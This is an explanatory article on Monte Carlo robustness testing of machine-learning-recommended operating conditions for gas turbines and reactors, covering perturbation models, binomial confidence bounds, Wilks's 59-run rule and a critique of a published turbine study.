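# Monte Carlo robustness testing of AI-recommended operating conditions in safety-critical engineering

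## How a Monte Carlo robustness test works

A Monte Carlo robustness test is a computer experiment on a recommended way of running a machine or an industrial plant. An engineer changes the recommendation slightly at random, computes how the machine or plant would respond, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The main result is the share of repeats in which every temperature, pressure and speed stayed within its limit. "Monte Carlo" refers to calculations based on repeated random sampling.

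Control engineers were already using Monte Carlo robustness tests on flight controllers in the 1980s. The recommendations being tested now often come from machine learning. A model fitted to a plant's own records predicts how the plant will behave, and a search program or an AI agent uses those predictions to propose an operating condition, which is the temperatures, pressures, flows and speeds at which to run. A set point is a value that the controls then have to hold. In a turbine or a reactor, a proposal can look excellent and still sit so close to a limit that ordinary variation carries the plant across it. The test can reveal this before anyone changes a setting.

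### From plant records to a recommended optimum

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to drive a rotor. In *Domain-Informed Operation Excellence of Gas Turbine System with Machine Learning*, Ashraf, Keshavarzzadeh and colleagues (2025) used operating records from a 395 MW turbine. They chose nine input variables, including fuel flow, compressor discharge pressure and outside air temperature. They then fitted a small neural network to each of three performance measures: power, thermal efficiency (the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity) and heat rate (the heat spent per unit of electricity). The three networks form a learned plant model, a function f that predicts performance from an operating condition x. The model is used in place of the turbine because no operator would let a search program try thousands of settings on the real one.

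A program called an optimiser then uses f to search for the input that gives the best value of a stated objective. The team fixed the turbine's required power and had the optimiser look for high efficiency and a low heat rate at that power. The condition it returns is the recommended optimum, x*. For 390 MW, x* included a fuel flow of 47.4 pounds per second, and the predicted efficiency was 43.02%.

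The best point often lies at or near a limit. Suppose efficiency rises as the combustion gas gets hotter, as it broadly does in gas turbines, and the only constraint is the temperature the metal can bear. Then moving any setting below that limit slightly closer to it improves efficiency, so the search ends at the limit. The search ends inside the permitted region only if the objective peaks there, which in this example means that efficiency starts to fall before the metal reaches its limit.

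In an extreme case, Ashraf and colleagues removed their method's Mahalanobis constraint, which keeps the optimiser near past operating data. The optimiser then set fuel flow to 28.56 pounds per second, the lowest value in the plant's operation, for almost every power setting between 185 and 395 MW. At 390 MW the predicted efficiency was 47.80%, though efficiency in the plant's records never exceeded 42.97%. This is weak evidence about optimisers in general because it comes from one turbine, and the limit was an edge of the search range, not a safety limit. The geometric argument is stronger. But the case does show another hazard, which is that a search for the best prediction tends to end where the model's errors favour the objective.

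### Three kinds of uncertainty

The prediction f(x*) can differ from what the turbine does for reasons that call for different remedies.

Input uncertainty is variation in the system's actual operating conditions. The set point for fuel flow may be 47.4 pounds per second, but the valve delivers a little more or less, the flow meter has some error, the gas varies in composition, and the weather changes. The outside air temperature ranged from 20 to 34 °C in this turbine's records.

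Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about a model's fitted values. A neural network has many adjustable weights, and more than one set of weights usually fits the data. A network retrained on a different selection of the same records will give nearly the same predictions where records are dense, but possibly quite different ones where they are sparse. More data in the sparse region would reduce these differences.

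Model-form error arises because the model omits or misstates something about the system, so it remains whatever values the parameters take. A network with no input for dirt on the compressor blades cannot respond to it, even after retraining. Models built from physical laws have model-form errors too. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, a survey of the process industries, that physics-based models take more labour to build but may hold beyond the conditions used to fit them, whereas data-driven models may not be valid far outside their training data. A common compromise is to train a learned component to correct a physical model's errors, but Lawrence and colleagues caution that the combination may do no better than the physical model alone once conditions differ drastically from the training set.

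The unconstrained turbine optimum gives an example of such errors. Heat rate in kilojoules per kilowatt-hour equals 3,600 divided by efficiency, and the extremes in the plant's records match this relation almost exactly. An efficiency of 47.80% therefore implies a heat rate of about 7,530, but the heat-rate network predicted 6,793, some 10% lower. Nothing in the model tied the two networks together, and their predictions became inconsistent away from the data. Parameter uncertainty and model-form error could both have contributed, and the published figures do not separate them.

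The basic Monte Carlo test accounts only for input uncertainty. Every run uses the same f, so an error in f is present in all of them and can't be detected from the count.

### The procedure

The steps below closely follow *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide to measurement uncertainty from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). A robustness test adds the fixed recommendation and the limits.

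1. Fix the recommendation x*. The optimiser takes no further part, and x* stays the same throughout.
2. State the limits, for instance a metal temperature of at most 510 °C, or power within 5 MW of the demand.
3. Choose a perturbation model: the probability distribution from which the random changes will come, with its size and its correlations.
4. Draw N changes from it, d₁ to d_N. Each dᵢ is a list with one entry for every input that varies.
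5. Compute the response yᵢ = f(x* + dᵢ) for each draw, and check it against the limits.
6. Summarise the N responses.

Step 3 requires most of the judgement, and a different choice there can change the test's conclusion. The later steps are arithmetic. OIML similarly says that setting up a measurement problem takes expert knowledge of the subject, while the propagation that follows does not.

Step 4 takes care when inputs vary together. In a gas turbine, fuel flow and compressor discharge pressure rise and fall with the load, so drawing them independently would produce combinations that rarely or never occur in operation. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) variation, the usual technique uses a covariance matrix V, which holds the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. The computer factors V into RᵀR, where R is a triangular matrix, draws a list z of independent standard Gaussian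 numbers, and calculates the input changes d = Rᵀz, which have the covariances in V. On a graph of two positively correlated inputs, these draws fill a tilted ellipse, whereas independent draws of equal variance would fill a circle.

A learned plant model is useful in step 5 because it runs quickly. A detailed physical simulation may take minutes or hours per run, so N has to stay small. A small neural network needs only a few matrix multiplications per run. For a model about that simple, OIML reports a million runs, including sorting the results, in a few seconds on an ordinary 2008 computer.

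In a real plant, controllers and operators react when a temperature starts to climb, but f(x* + dᵢ) leaves out these reactions unless the model includes them. The plant may therefore perform better or worse than in the test, depending on how good the reactions are.

### What the summaries mean

The mean of the responses is ȳ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ, and their variance is s² = Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² / (N − 1). The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is in the same units as the response.

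When f is curved, the mean generally differs from f(x*), the prediction for the undisturbed recommendation. With one input and small, symmetric changes of standard deviation σ, the mean is approximately f(x*) + ½ f″(x*) σ², where f″ measures the curvature. At a peak, the curvature is negative and any small change lowers the predicted performance, so the mean falls below f(x*). The drop is larger for a sharp peak than for a broad one, so an engineer may well prefer a slightly lower but flatter peak.

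A response interval describes the spread of the simulated responses as the range between two of their quantiles. With 1,000 runs, the 95% response interval extends from the 25th to the 975th response in ascending order. OIML calls this a coverage interval and advises against the name "confidence interval", because in statistics that term already means a range for an unknown quantity, computed from limited data by a method with a stated long-run success rate. Ashraf and colleagues do use the term "95% confidence interval" for the range between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of their perturbed turbine runs. A confidence interval for a mean shrinks towards zero width as the number of runs grows, while a response interval settles at a fixed width, because adding runs does not reduce the variation in the turbine's conditions.

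The most direct summary of safety is the share of runs that satisfy every limit. If K of the N runs do, 1 − K/N estimates the failure probability, which is the probability under the perturbation model that the system breaks at least one stated limit. Counting run by run also handles several limits at once without extra theory. For example, if two limits each fail in 0.6% of runs, the system as a whole can fail in anywhere from 0.6% of runs, if the same draws break both limits, to 1.2%, if the failures never coincide. The count gives this combined rate directly, which separate intervals for the two quantities would not.

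### A worked example

Suppose the learned plant model predicts a metal temperature of 500 °C at a given setting, and the limit is 510 °C. The margin, which is the distance between the prediction and the limit, is 10 °C. Suppose also that variation in the inputs gives the metal temperature a bell-shaped distribution around 500 °C, with a standard deviation of 4 °C.

The limit then lies (510 − 500)/4 = 2.5 standard deviations above the prediction. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.5 standard deviations about 0.62% of the time, so the failure probability is about 6 runs in 1,000. Here a table of the Gaussian distribution gives the answer without simulation. Simulation becomes useful when f is curved or the inputs are not Gaussian, because the table then no longer applies.

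The mean is 500 °C, the variance is 16, and the 95% response interval runs from 492.2 to 507.8 °C, entirely below the limit. This interval leaves out the outermost 5% of runs, including the failures, so someone who looked only at the interval could conclude that the setting was safe.

An optimiser that gains efficiency by running hotter uses up the margin, and the failure probability climbs quickly as it does so:

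| Predicted metal temperature | Margin to 510 °C | Failure probability | Expected failures in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 498 °C | 12 °C | 0.13% | 1 |
| 500 °C | 10 °C | 0.62% | 6 |
| 502 °C | 8 °C | 2.3% | 23 |
| 504 °C | 6 °C | 6.7% | 67 |
| 506 °C | 4 °C | 16% | 159 |
| 510 °C | 0 °C | 50% | 500 |

The last row is the answer to an optimiser that stops exactly at the limit. With symmetric variation, half of all runs then fail.

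The 0.62% estimate needs confidence limits, because a single batch of 1,000 runs could easily contain 3 failures or 10. It also depends heavily on the assumed 4 °C; at 5 °C, the failure probability would be 2.3%. Finally, it assumes the model's prediction of 500 °C is correct. If the network predicts 3 °C too low at this setting, the true centre is 503 °C and the true failure probability is about 4%, more than six times the 0.62% that the test would still give.

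The arithmetic is the same whether the 4 °C describes fluctuation or ignorance, but the resulting probability means different things. If the 4 °C describes fluctuation from hour to hour, the turbine should spend about 0.62% of its time over the limit. If it describes ignorance about a constant offset, such as a thermometer's fixed error, the turbine is either always within its limit or always over it, and 0.62% is the chance that it is always over. OIML takes the second view of its distributions, treating them as statements of what someone knows about a quantity. A plant operator would probably want to know which is meant, since a brief excursion over the limit damages metal differently from a permanent one.

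### Comparison with changing one variable at a time

In a simpler check, engineers raise and lower each input in turn, hold the others at their recommended values, and see how far the response moves. This takes 18 runs for nine inputs. The check is reasonable, but it can pass a setting that fails when more than one input changes at once.

The 4 °C standard deviation in the example could come from two independent causes, fuel flow and cooling-air temperature, each of which alone gives the metal temperature a standard deviation of 2.83 °C (the variances add: 8 + 8 = 16). Raising either cause alone by three standard deviations, normally a severe test, brings the metal to 508.5 °C, so both checks pass. But the metal reaches the 510 °C limit when both causes are up by only 1.77 standard deviations at the same time, and the failure probability is still 0.62%. If the two causes tend to rise together,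 with a correlation of 0.5, the failure probability increases to about 2.1%, while the one-at-a-time results stay the same.

A one-at-a-time check cannot detect interactions between inputs. If the response contains a term proportional to the product of two changes, that term is always zero in the check because at least one of the two changes is zero.

A version of the check that relies on slopes has a weakness at an optimum. At the top of a smooth hill the slope is zero in every direction, so the calculation shows no effect from small changes. OIML gives an example with the same structure from the calibration of microwave power meters, where the quantity of interest is a loss equal to X₁² + X₂². When the best estimate of both inputs is zero, both slopes are zero and the first-order formula gives zero uncertainty, even though the expected loss is the sum of the two inputs' variances. Random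 sampling detects this effect because it evaluates the function itself at points away from the best estimate.

The simple check still has one advantage, because it shows the engineer which input is responsible. A Monte Carlo count of 6 failures in 1,000 does not. OIML suggests finding the responsible input by rerunning the simulation with all inputs but one held fixed, so in practice the two methods are used together.

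### Origins

One source of the method is metrology, the science of measurement. The standard international guide on measurement uncertainty (the GUM) dates from the 1990s. Its usual method replaces the model with a straight-line approximation and treats the result as having a bell-shaped distribution, or nearly so. A draft of June 1992 named Monte Carlo calculation as the alternative where the approximation fails, but the published text mentioned only "other analytical or numerical methods". The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the GUM, published a Monte Carlo procedure in 2008 as a supplement, JCGM 101:2008, and OIML reissued it as one of its own guides. Under the supplement, the older method remains the first choice wherever it can be shown to work. The two methods can give similar results. For the calibration of a gauge block, a metal standard of length, the older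 method gave a standard uncertainty of 32 nanometres and the Monte Carlo method gave 36. The supplement uses Monte Carlo calculation to determine how well a single measured quantity is known, and robustness testing extended the same calculation to whether that quantity stays below a limit.

Control engineers had addressed that question earlier. Stengel and Ryan, in *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems*, a 1989 conference paper, traced the idea of a "probability of instability" to a 1980 article by Stengel, which applied it to Space Shuttle flight control. They objected that existing stability guarantees were often too conservative and only weakly related to variations in the physical system. Their method draws the plant's physical parameters at random, whereas the turbine test varies the inputs. It then computes the system's eigenvalues (numbers that determine whether a disturbance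 dies away or grows) for each draw and counts the draws in which at least one eigenvalue indicates growth. In one example, a nominally stable controller had an estimated 0.48 probability of instability when a single parameter varied. The estimate fell to 0.27 when the parameter was drawn from a uniform distribution, which has no tails, instead of a Gaussian one. Ray and Stengel, in *A monte carlo approach to the analysis of control system robustness*, extended the method from stability to performance, using a flexible robot arm as the test case. The 1989 paper had left open how far one could trust an estimate from a small number of draws. To address this, Stengel and Ryan (1991), in *Stochastic robustness of linear time-invariant control systems*, added confidence intervals for the probability of instability.

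## What a given number of runs can establish

A robustness test produces a count of failures, and the same statistics apply whether the runs simulate a turbine or a reactor. If the draws are independent, N runs behave like N tosses of a biased coin, where p is the probability that a run fails.

### Sampling error

Give a run the score 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes. The average score is p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the average squared score is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The estimate p̂ is the sum of the N scores divided by N. Variances of independent scores add, which gives the sum a variance of Np(1 − p), and dividing by N then divides the variance by N². The standard deviation of the estimate, known as its standard error, is therefore

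√(p(1 − p)/N).

In the earlier example, where the metal temperature exceeds 510 °C in 0.62% of draws, 1,000 runs give a standard error of 0.25 percentage points. A batch of that size would typically contain about 4 to 9 failures. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

The inputs may be correlated within a run, but the formula holds only if the runs are independent of each other. Replacing the random draws with 1,000 consecutive minutes of plant records would violate this, since conditions barely change from one minute to the next. The estimate would look more precise than it is.

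A common 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate p̂, with the standard error calculated using p̂ in place of the unknown p. It works well when failures are plentiful. For one failure in 1,000 runs, it extends from −0.10% to 0.30%, which includes impossible negative probabilities. For no failures in 1,000 runs, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that the system can't fail.

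### When every run passes

A single run passes with probability 1 − p, so all N pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.30%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound for N clean runs is close to 3/N, or about 1% for 300 runs and 0.1% for 3,000.

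The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. If the true failure probability is above 0.30%, fewer than 5% of such tests will produce no failures. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular setting's failure probability is below 0.30%. That chance would also depend on what the engineer knew beforehand.

The distinction matters when an optimiser or an AI agent supplies many candidates. Suppose 20 recommendations all have failure probabilities just above 0.30%, and each gets its own 1,000-run test. The chance that at least one test shows no failures is about 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An engineer who chose a candidate with no failures and quoted the 0.30% bound would be wrong, because all 20 exceed it. Testing the chosen candidate again with fresh draws avoids this problem.

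### When some runs fail

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, extends this reasoning to any number of failures F. The chance of exactly i failures in N runs is C(N, i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(N−i), where C(N, i) counts the ways of choosing which i runs fail. The upper end of the interval, p_U, is the value of p at which F or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance. The lower end, p_L, is the value at which F or more would have a 2.5% chance:

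Σ C(N, i) p_Uⁱ (1 − p_U)^(N−i) = 0.025, summing from i = 0 to F

Σ C(N, i) p_Lⁱ (1 − p_L)^(N−i) = 0.025, summing from i = F to N

A computer solves both equations at once, and when F = 0 the lower end is zero. An engineer who needs only an upper bound can put the whole 5% on that side, which gives the 0.30% above.

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Estimate | 95% interval | 95% upper bound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
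| 0 | 0% | 0 to 0.37% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.003 to 0.56% | 0.47% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.06 to 0.87% | 0.77% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.22 to 1.30% | 1.18% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.48 to 1.83% | 1.69% |

Six failures, the expected number at 500 °C, rule out the 2.3% failure probability at 502 °C but not the 1.2% probability at 501 °C.

"Exact" means that the method uses the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation to it. Over many repetitions, at least 95% of the intervals contain p, whatever its value. The percentage is usually somewhat higher because failures come in whole numbers, so the intervals are a little wider than necessary.

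### Choosing the number of runs in advance

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size before the engineer knows anything about p. It limits the chance that the estimate misses by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for N gives N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). An error of at most one percentage point (ε = 0.01), with a 5% risk of a larger error (δ = 0.05), requires 18,445 runs.

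Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, p = 0.5, where the variance is greatest, so its bound is loose when failures are rare. If all 18,445 runs pass, it guarantees only that p is below 1%, while the zero-failure formula puts the bound at 0.016%. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists both Hoeffding-type and Clopper-Pearson bounds as tools for bounding the risk of robots and self-driving cars. Clopper-Pearson is much better for small failure probabilities, but Hoeffding's inequality also covers averages of any bounded quantity, such as the share of each run that a turbine spends over its limit.

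None of these formulas includes the number of uncertain variables. Each run yields one pass or fail however many inputs vary, and the count depends only on p and N. A grid with ten values for each of nine inputs, by contrast, would take a billion runs.

Adding inputs still makes other parts of the work harder. The perturbation model has 36 pairwise correlations to specify for nine inputs, and more than 400,000 for 900. Shockling notes in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, a 2015 conference paper from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, that fitting a surrogate for a physical simulation takes more simulations as inputs are added. A learned plant model is such a surrogate, so it may need more training data as inputs are added, even though the Monte Carlo test doesn't need more runs.

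### Wilks's 59-run rule

When each run takes hours, engineers need to know the smallest number of runs that supports a useful claim. Nuclear engineers face this problem when they simulate a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, heats up. The US regulation *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR) caps the calculated cladding temperature at 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). It also requires a "high level of probability" that the reactor stays within this and the other limits once the analysis accounts for uncertainty, but it does not specify a number of runs.

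The usual number of runs, 59, comes from work that Samuel Wilks published in 1941. *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* explains that his equation gives the sample size at which the smallest and largest values enclose a chosen share of any continuous population, with a chosen probability. Reactor analysts usually need only the upper limit. Let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs stay below. One run stays below T with probability 0.95, and all N runs do so with probability 0.95^N, so the hottest run reaches T or more with probability 1 − 0.95^N. Since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.0510 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485, 59 is the smallest number of runs for which this probability is at least 95%.

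The analyst then compares the hottest of the 59 runs with the limit. If that run is within the limit, the analyst can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the possible outcomes are too. This does not require the outcomes to follow a bell-shaped distribution. The number 59 comes from solving the earlier zero-failure bound for N with p = 5%.

A larger sample can include some failures and still support the same "95/95" claim. The first two columns below follow from Shockling's table, and the third is a binomial calculation for a setting whose true failure probability is 1%, well below the 5% limit.

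| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance that the 1% setting passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

So the 59-run test would reject this perfectly acceptable setting almost half the time. The extra runs buy fewer false alarms.

Shockling measured the same effect in degrees, treating a database of about 2,700 accident simulations as the whole population. In that database, 95% of peak cladding temperatures were below 966 °C. Shockling drew 59 results at random, took the highest as the predicted upper limit, and repeated this 10,000 times. The predictions averaged 83 °C above the true value. The average excess fell to about 50 °C with 124 runs, using the third-highest result, and to about 39 °C with 181 runs, using the fifth-highest. About 5% of predictions were too low at every sample size, as the theory guarantees for random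 draws, but these shortfalls were smaller with larger samples. Shockling concludes that regulators and plant operators both have reason to prefer larger samples.

Analysts who want upper bounds on two quantities, such as cladding temperature and oxidation, need 93 runs instead of 59 if they take the highest value of each and assume nothing about how the two are related. A pass-or-fail test still needs only 59 runs. If all of them satisfy both limits, the probability of breaking either limit is below 5% with 95% confidence, because satisfying both counts as a single event.

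The 95/95 standard grew out of regulatory guidance and industry practice. In *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a 95% probability level, mainly for consistency with standard engineering practice. The guide's basic method did not require a confidence level. An analyst who could justify a bell-shaped distribution could add two standard deviations to the mean. According to Shockling, in US practice "high probability" has since come to mean 95% probability with 95% confidence, and engineers now apply Wilks's theorem widely. In Germany, *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) likewise describes a criterion under which the cladding must stay below 1,200 °C with a probability of at least 95%.

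The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed optional alternative cooling criteria in July 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the commission aimed to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### The cost of rare failures

Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative error, √((1 − p)/(pN)), which is close to 1/√(pN) when p is small. Since pN is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 expected failures, or about 10⁸ runs when p = 10⁻⁶.

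A physical simulation that takes ten minutes per run would need about 1,900 years of computing to complete 10⁸ runs. He and colleagues also object that plain sampling would take an impractically large number of runs for aircraft and self-driving cars. They point to methods that concentrate on failures, including importance sampling and subset simulation. A learned plant model that takes a millisecond per run, however, could complete 10⁸ runs in 28 hours on one processor.

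The harder problem is whether the assumed variation is accurate enough to justify such precision. If the variation is normally distributed, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a limit 4.75 standard deviations from the mean. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, the failure probability is nearly eight times higher, so a 10% sampling error is fairly unimportant by comparison.

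Showing that p is below 10⁻⁶ takes fewer runs than estimating it, because 3 million runs without a failure are enough. But a system with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁶ would pass that test only 5% of the time, and even a system at 10⁻⁷ would fail it about one time in four.

### The interval that shrinks and the interval that does not

In the metal-temperature example, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 500 ± 0.25 °C after 1,000 runs and 500 ± 0.025 °C after 100,000. The response interval stays about 15.6 °C wide, but the extra runs locate its ends more precisely, reducing the uncertainty in the upper end from about 0.7 °C to 0.07 °C. Narrowing the response interval would require a change to the plant, such as a steadier fuel valve.

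Reporting the wrong interval can therefore hide a hazard. Someone who read "500 ± 0.025 °C" as the range of metal temperatures would think the turbine could not exceed a 510 °C limit, but it does in 0.62% of draws.

Wilks's upper limit is a third kind of quantity, a tolerance limit. NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals for Any Data Nonparametric*, the documentation for a statistics package, explains that a tolerance interval describes a share of the distribution, not a parameter such as the mean. As N grows, a 95/95 limit approaches the temperature that 95% of runs stay below.

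### Failures per draw and failures per hour

To work out how often the turbine will overheat from a failure probability of 0.62% per draw, the engineer also needs to know how quickly conditions change, because the test does not model time. If the turbine meets new, independent conditions every minute, it should be over the limit for about one minute in 161, or roughly once every 2.7 hours. If each set of conditions lasts a day, it should be over the limit for about one day in 161. The share of time over the limit is the same in both cases, but the number of excursions differs by a factor of 1,440.

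Safety targets come in different units. He et al. cite 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. To compare 1,000 failure-free draws with the aircraft target, an engineer must first decide how many draws represent a flight hour. The zero-failure formula also applies to failure-free operation in the field, where engineers count hours or missions instead of simulated runs.

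A 5% failure probability can be tolerable in a nuclear analysis because it is a probability per accident, and the accident itself is rare. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's advisory committee, ACRS, describes draft guidance that applies traditional conservative analysis to events with a frequency of at least 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. If an accident at that threshold exceeds a limit 5% of the time, the limit is exceeded with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, or once in 200,000 reactor-years.

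### What the guarantees assume

Every guarantee here is conditional on the perturbation model and on the model being run. He et al. split the risk into four terms: the observed failure rate, the sampling error, and the errors in simulating the system and its environment. If the four terms together are below a threshold, so is the real risk. In a plant test, the last two terms are errors in the function f and in the perturbation model, and extra runs don't reduce them.

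A million runs of the earlier network that predicted 3 °C too low would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.61% to 0.64% for the failure probability. That interval would be correct for the network, but the turbine's actual failure probability would be about 4%.

The perturbation model also determines which population the result describes. Shockling gives the example of a claim about accidents in January, for which the analyst should draw containment temperatures only from January conditions. Similarly, testing a turbine under weather sampled from a whole year would reveal little about its failure probability in a heatwave.

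Shockling also examined errors in the accident code. Random errors with a standard deviation of 44 °C raised the achieved confidence from 95% to about 97% with 59 runs and 98% with 181, because they spread the results and pushed the highest ones up. A code that predicts too high also raises the achieved confidence, and analysts often build in this bias deliberately.

An optimiser is more likely to produce the opposite bias, because it favours settings where the model's predictions are too optimistic. If such a bias lowered every prediction in Shockling's first experiment by 44 °C, the 59-run predictions would still average about 39 °C above the true value, because small samples give a large excess. The 181-run predictions would average a few degrees below the true value, so the larger sample would give the less safe answer.

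## Tests that perturb the inputs of a learned plant model

Ashraf and colleagues ran the basic test, which varies only the inputs, on their learned model of the 395 MW gas turbine. Their paper also includes plainly wrong optima, so readers can compare the test's results for good and bad recommendations.

### How the 395 MW test worked

The nine inputs were the fuel flow, the pressure and temperature of the compressed air, the fuel gas temperature at two points, the exhaust temperature, and the temperature, pressure and humidity of the outside air. The team trained each network on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. The root-mean-square error on the test records (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.40 percentage points for efficiency, 1.16 MW for power and 99 kJ/kWh for heat rate. The training errors were only slightly smaller, so there is little sign that the networks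 memorised their training records.

Some of these inputs are not really settings. The exhaust temperature largely follows from the fuel and air flows, so an operator cannot choose it separately, but the optimiser searches over nine free numbers. The Mahalanobis constraint should rule out impossible combinations. It requires

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) ≤ τ,

where μ lists the average values of the inputs in the records, Σ is their covariance matrix, and τ is a tolerance that the user chooses. The left-hand side is the Mahalanobis distance. For a single variable, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. For several variables, the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives much more weight to departures from the usual correlations. Suppose fuel flow and compressor pressure have a correlation of 0.95. If both are one standard deviation above average, the distance is 1.0. If fuel flow is one standard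 deviation above and pressure is one below, the distance is 6.3, even though neither value is unusual on its own.

For a power target of 390 MW, the team set the tolerance to 0.9, which is hard to interpret. The recommended fuel flow of 47.4 pounds per second is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and a Mahalanobis distance cannot be smaller than the deviation of any one variable. The recommendation would therefore break the constraint as printed, so the software presumably used a different scale or different reference data. *Two-stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems* (Ansar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same turbine's records, used the 95th percentile of the distances in the records, which is a clearer limit. For eight inputs with a joint Gaussian distribution, that limit would be about 3.9.

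In the robustness test, the team added Gaussian noise to each recommended input, with a standard deviation equal to 1% of that variable's standard deviation in the records. They drew 1,000 sets of noise, ran the noisy inputs through the networks, and repeated this for 50 rounds. The noise was very small, at 0.06 pounds per second for fuel flow, 0.4 psi for compressor pressure and 0.04 °C for outside air temperature. The paper describes no correlations between the noise on different inputs.

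For a power target of 305 MW, one round gave an efficiency of 40.99 ± 0.16%, a power of 304.98 ± 2.20 MW and a heat rate of 8,820 ± 32.81 kJ/kWh. The team concluded that the solution was fairly robust. They also found that the average response barely changed between rounds and stayed close to the prediction for undisturbed inputs.

The steady averages provide little evidence about the turbine. An average of 1,000 runs has a standard error about 32 times smaller than the standard deviation of a single run, so the 50 averages were bound to agree closely. With noise this small, the curvature of a smooth network also has almost no effect on the average.

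The team also set no pass mark and judged the intervals by how narrow they looked. Efficiency, power and heat rate measure performance, so to estimate a failure probability, the team would have needed a model of a quantity with a safety limit, such as metal temperature.

### What the ± figures mean

The "± 0.16" in this paper is probably the full width of the interval, not the distance from its centre to either end, which is what "±" normally means. The methods section defines the interval as the 97.5% quantile minus the 2.5% quantile. Ashraf and colleagues give nearly the same figures in the journal version.

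The size of the figures is also weak evidence that they are full widths. If they are, noise of 1% of a standard deviation in each input produced variation of 0.9% to 1.7% of a standard deviation in the outputs. If they are half-widths, the output variation was twice as large, which is still possible for a network with strongly correlated inputs. In either case, the intervals are narrow mainly because the noise was small, and ten times as much noise would make them roughly ten times as wide.

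The table compares the spreads with the networks' errors on the test records. The last column gives the test error multiplied by 1.96, which assumes that the errors are normally distributed around zero.

| Quantity | Figure after "±" | Half-width, if that figure is the full width | Test error | 95% range of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (percentage points) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.40 | ± 0.78 |
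| Power (MW) | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.16 | ± 2.3 |
| Heat rate (kJ/kWh) | 32.81 | 16.4 | 99 | ± 194 |

On the full-width reading, the range of errors is about ten times the simulated range for efficiency, twelve times for heat rate and twice for power. The other reading halves these ratios. Part of the test error is scatter in the plant's measurements, so the table overstates the networks' own error. Even so, efficiency would often differ from the predicted 40.99% by more than a tenth of a point. Elsewhere in the paper, the team calculated 95% prediction intervals from the networks' errors, but the ± figures for the recommended optima do not include them.

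### Wrong optima also look stable

In the paper's most informative test, Ashraf and colleagues examined extrapolation by retraining the networks on records up to 380 MW and keeping those from 381 to 395 MW for comparison. They then had the optimiser recommend operating conditions for 385, 390 and 395 MW, allowing it to go well beyond the highest input values in the training data. With the Mahalanobis constraint, the recommended fuel flow and compressor pressure were close to the plant's actual values. This agreement is not fully independent evidence, because the team had adjusted the tolerance until the solution met the power target and fell within the ellipses drawn around the plant data. Without the constraint, the predicted efficiency and heat rate were far outside the plant's operating range.

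The team then perturbed both sets of optima with noise of 1.2% of a standard deviation:

| Spread of | With the constraint | Without the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Heat rate (kJ/kWh) | 36 to 40 | 41 to 42 |
| Power (MW) | 2.2 | 2.6 to 2.8 |
| Efficiency (percentage points) | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.22 to 0.23 |

Ashraf and colleagues suggest the spreads are wider without the constraint because those optima are farther from the training data. That may be true, but the difference is too small to serve as a warning. At 1% noise, a heat-rate spread of 41 to 42 kJ/kWh would shrink to 34 or 35, almost the same as the 33 kJ/kWh at 305 MW, which is near the middle of the records.

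An ordinary operating point can have a much wider spread. *Multi-Objective Robust Operation-Optimization of Gas Turbine System* (Ashraf, Jamil and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier test at the same plant, in which the heat-rate spread was ±94 kJ/kWh at 220 to 225 MW and ±36 kJ/kWh at 390 to 395 MW. The comparison is loose because the paper does not give the size of the noise and the networks were of a different type. But a cut-off strict enough to reject the impossible optima could well have rejected the ordinary point at 220 to 225 MW too.

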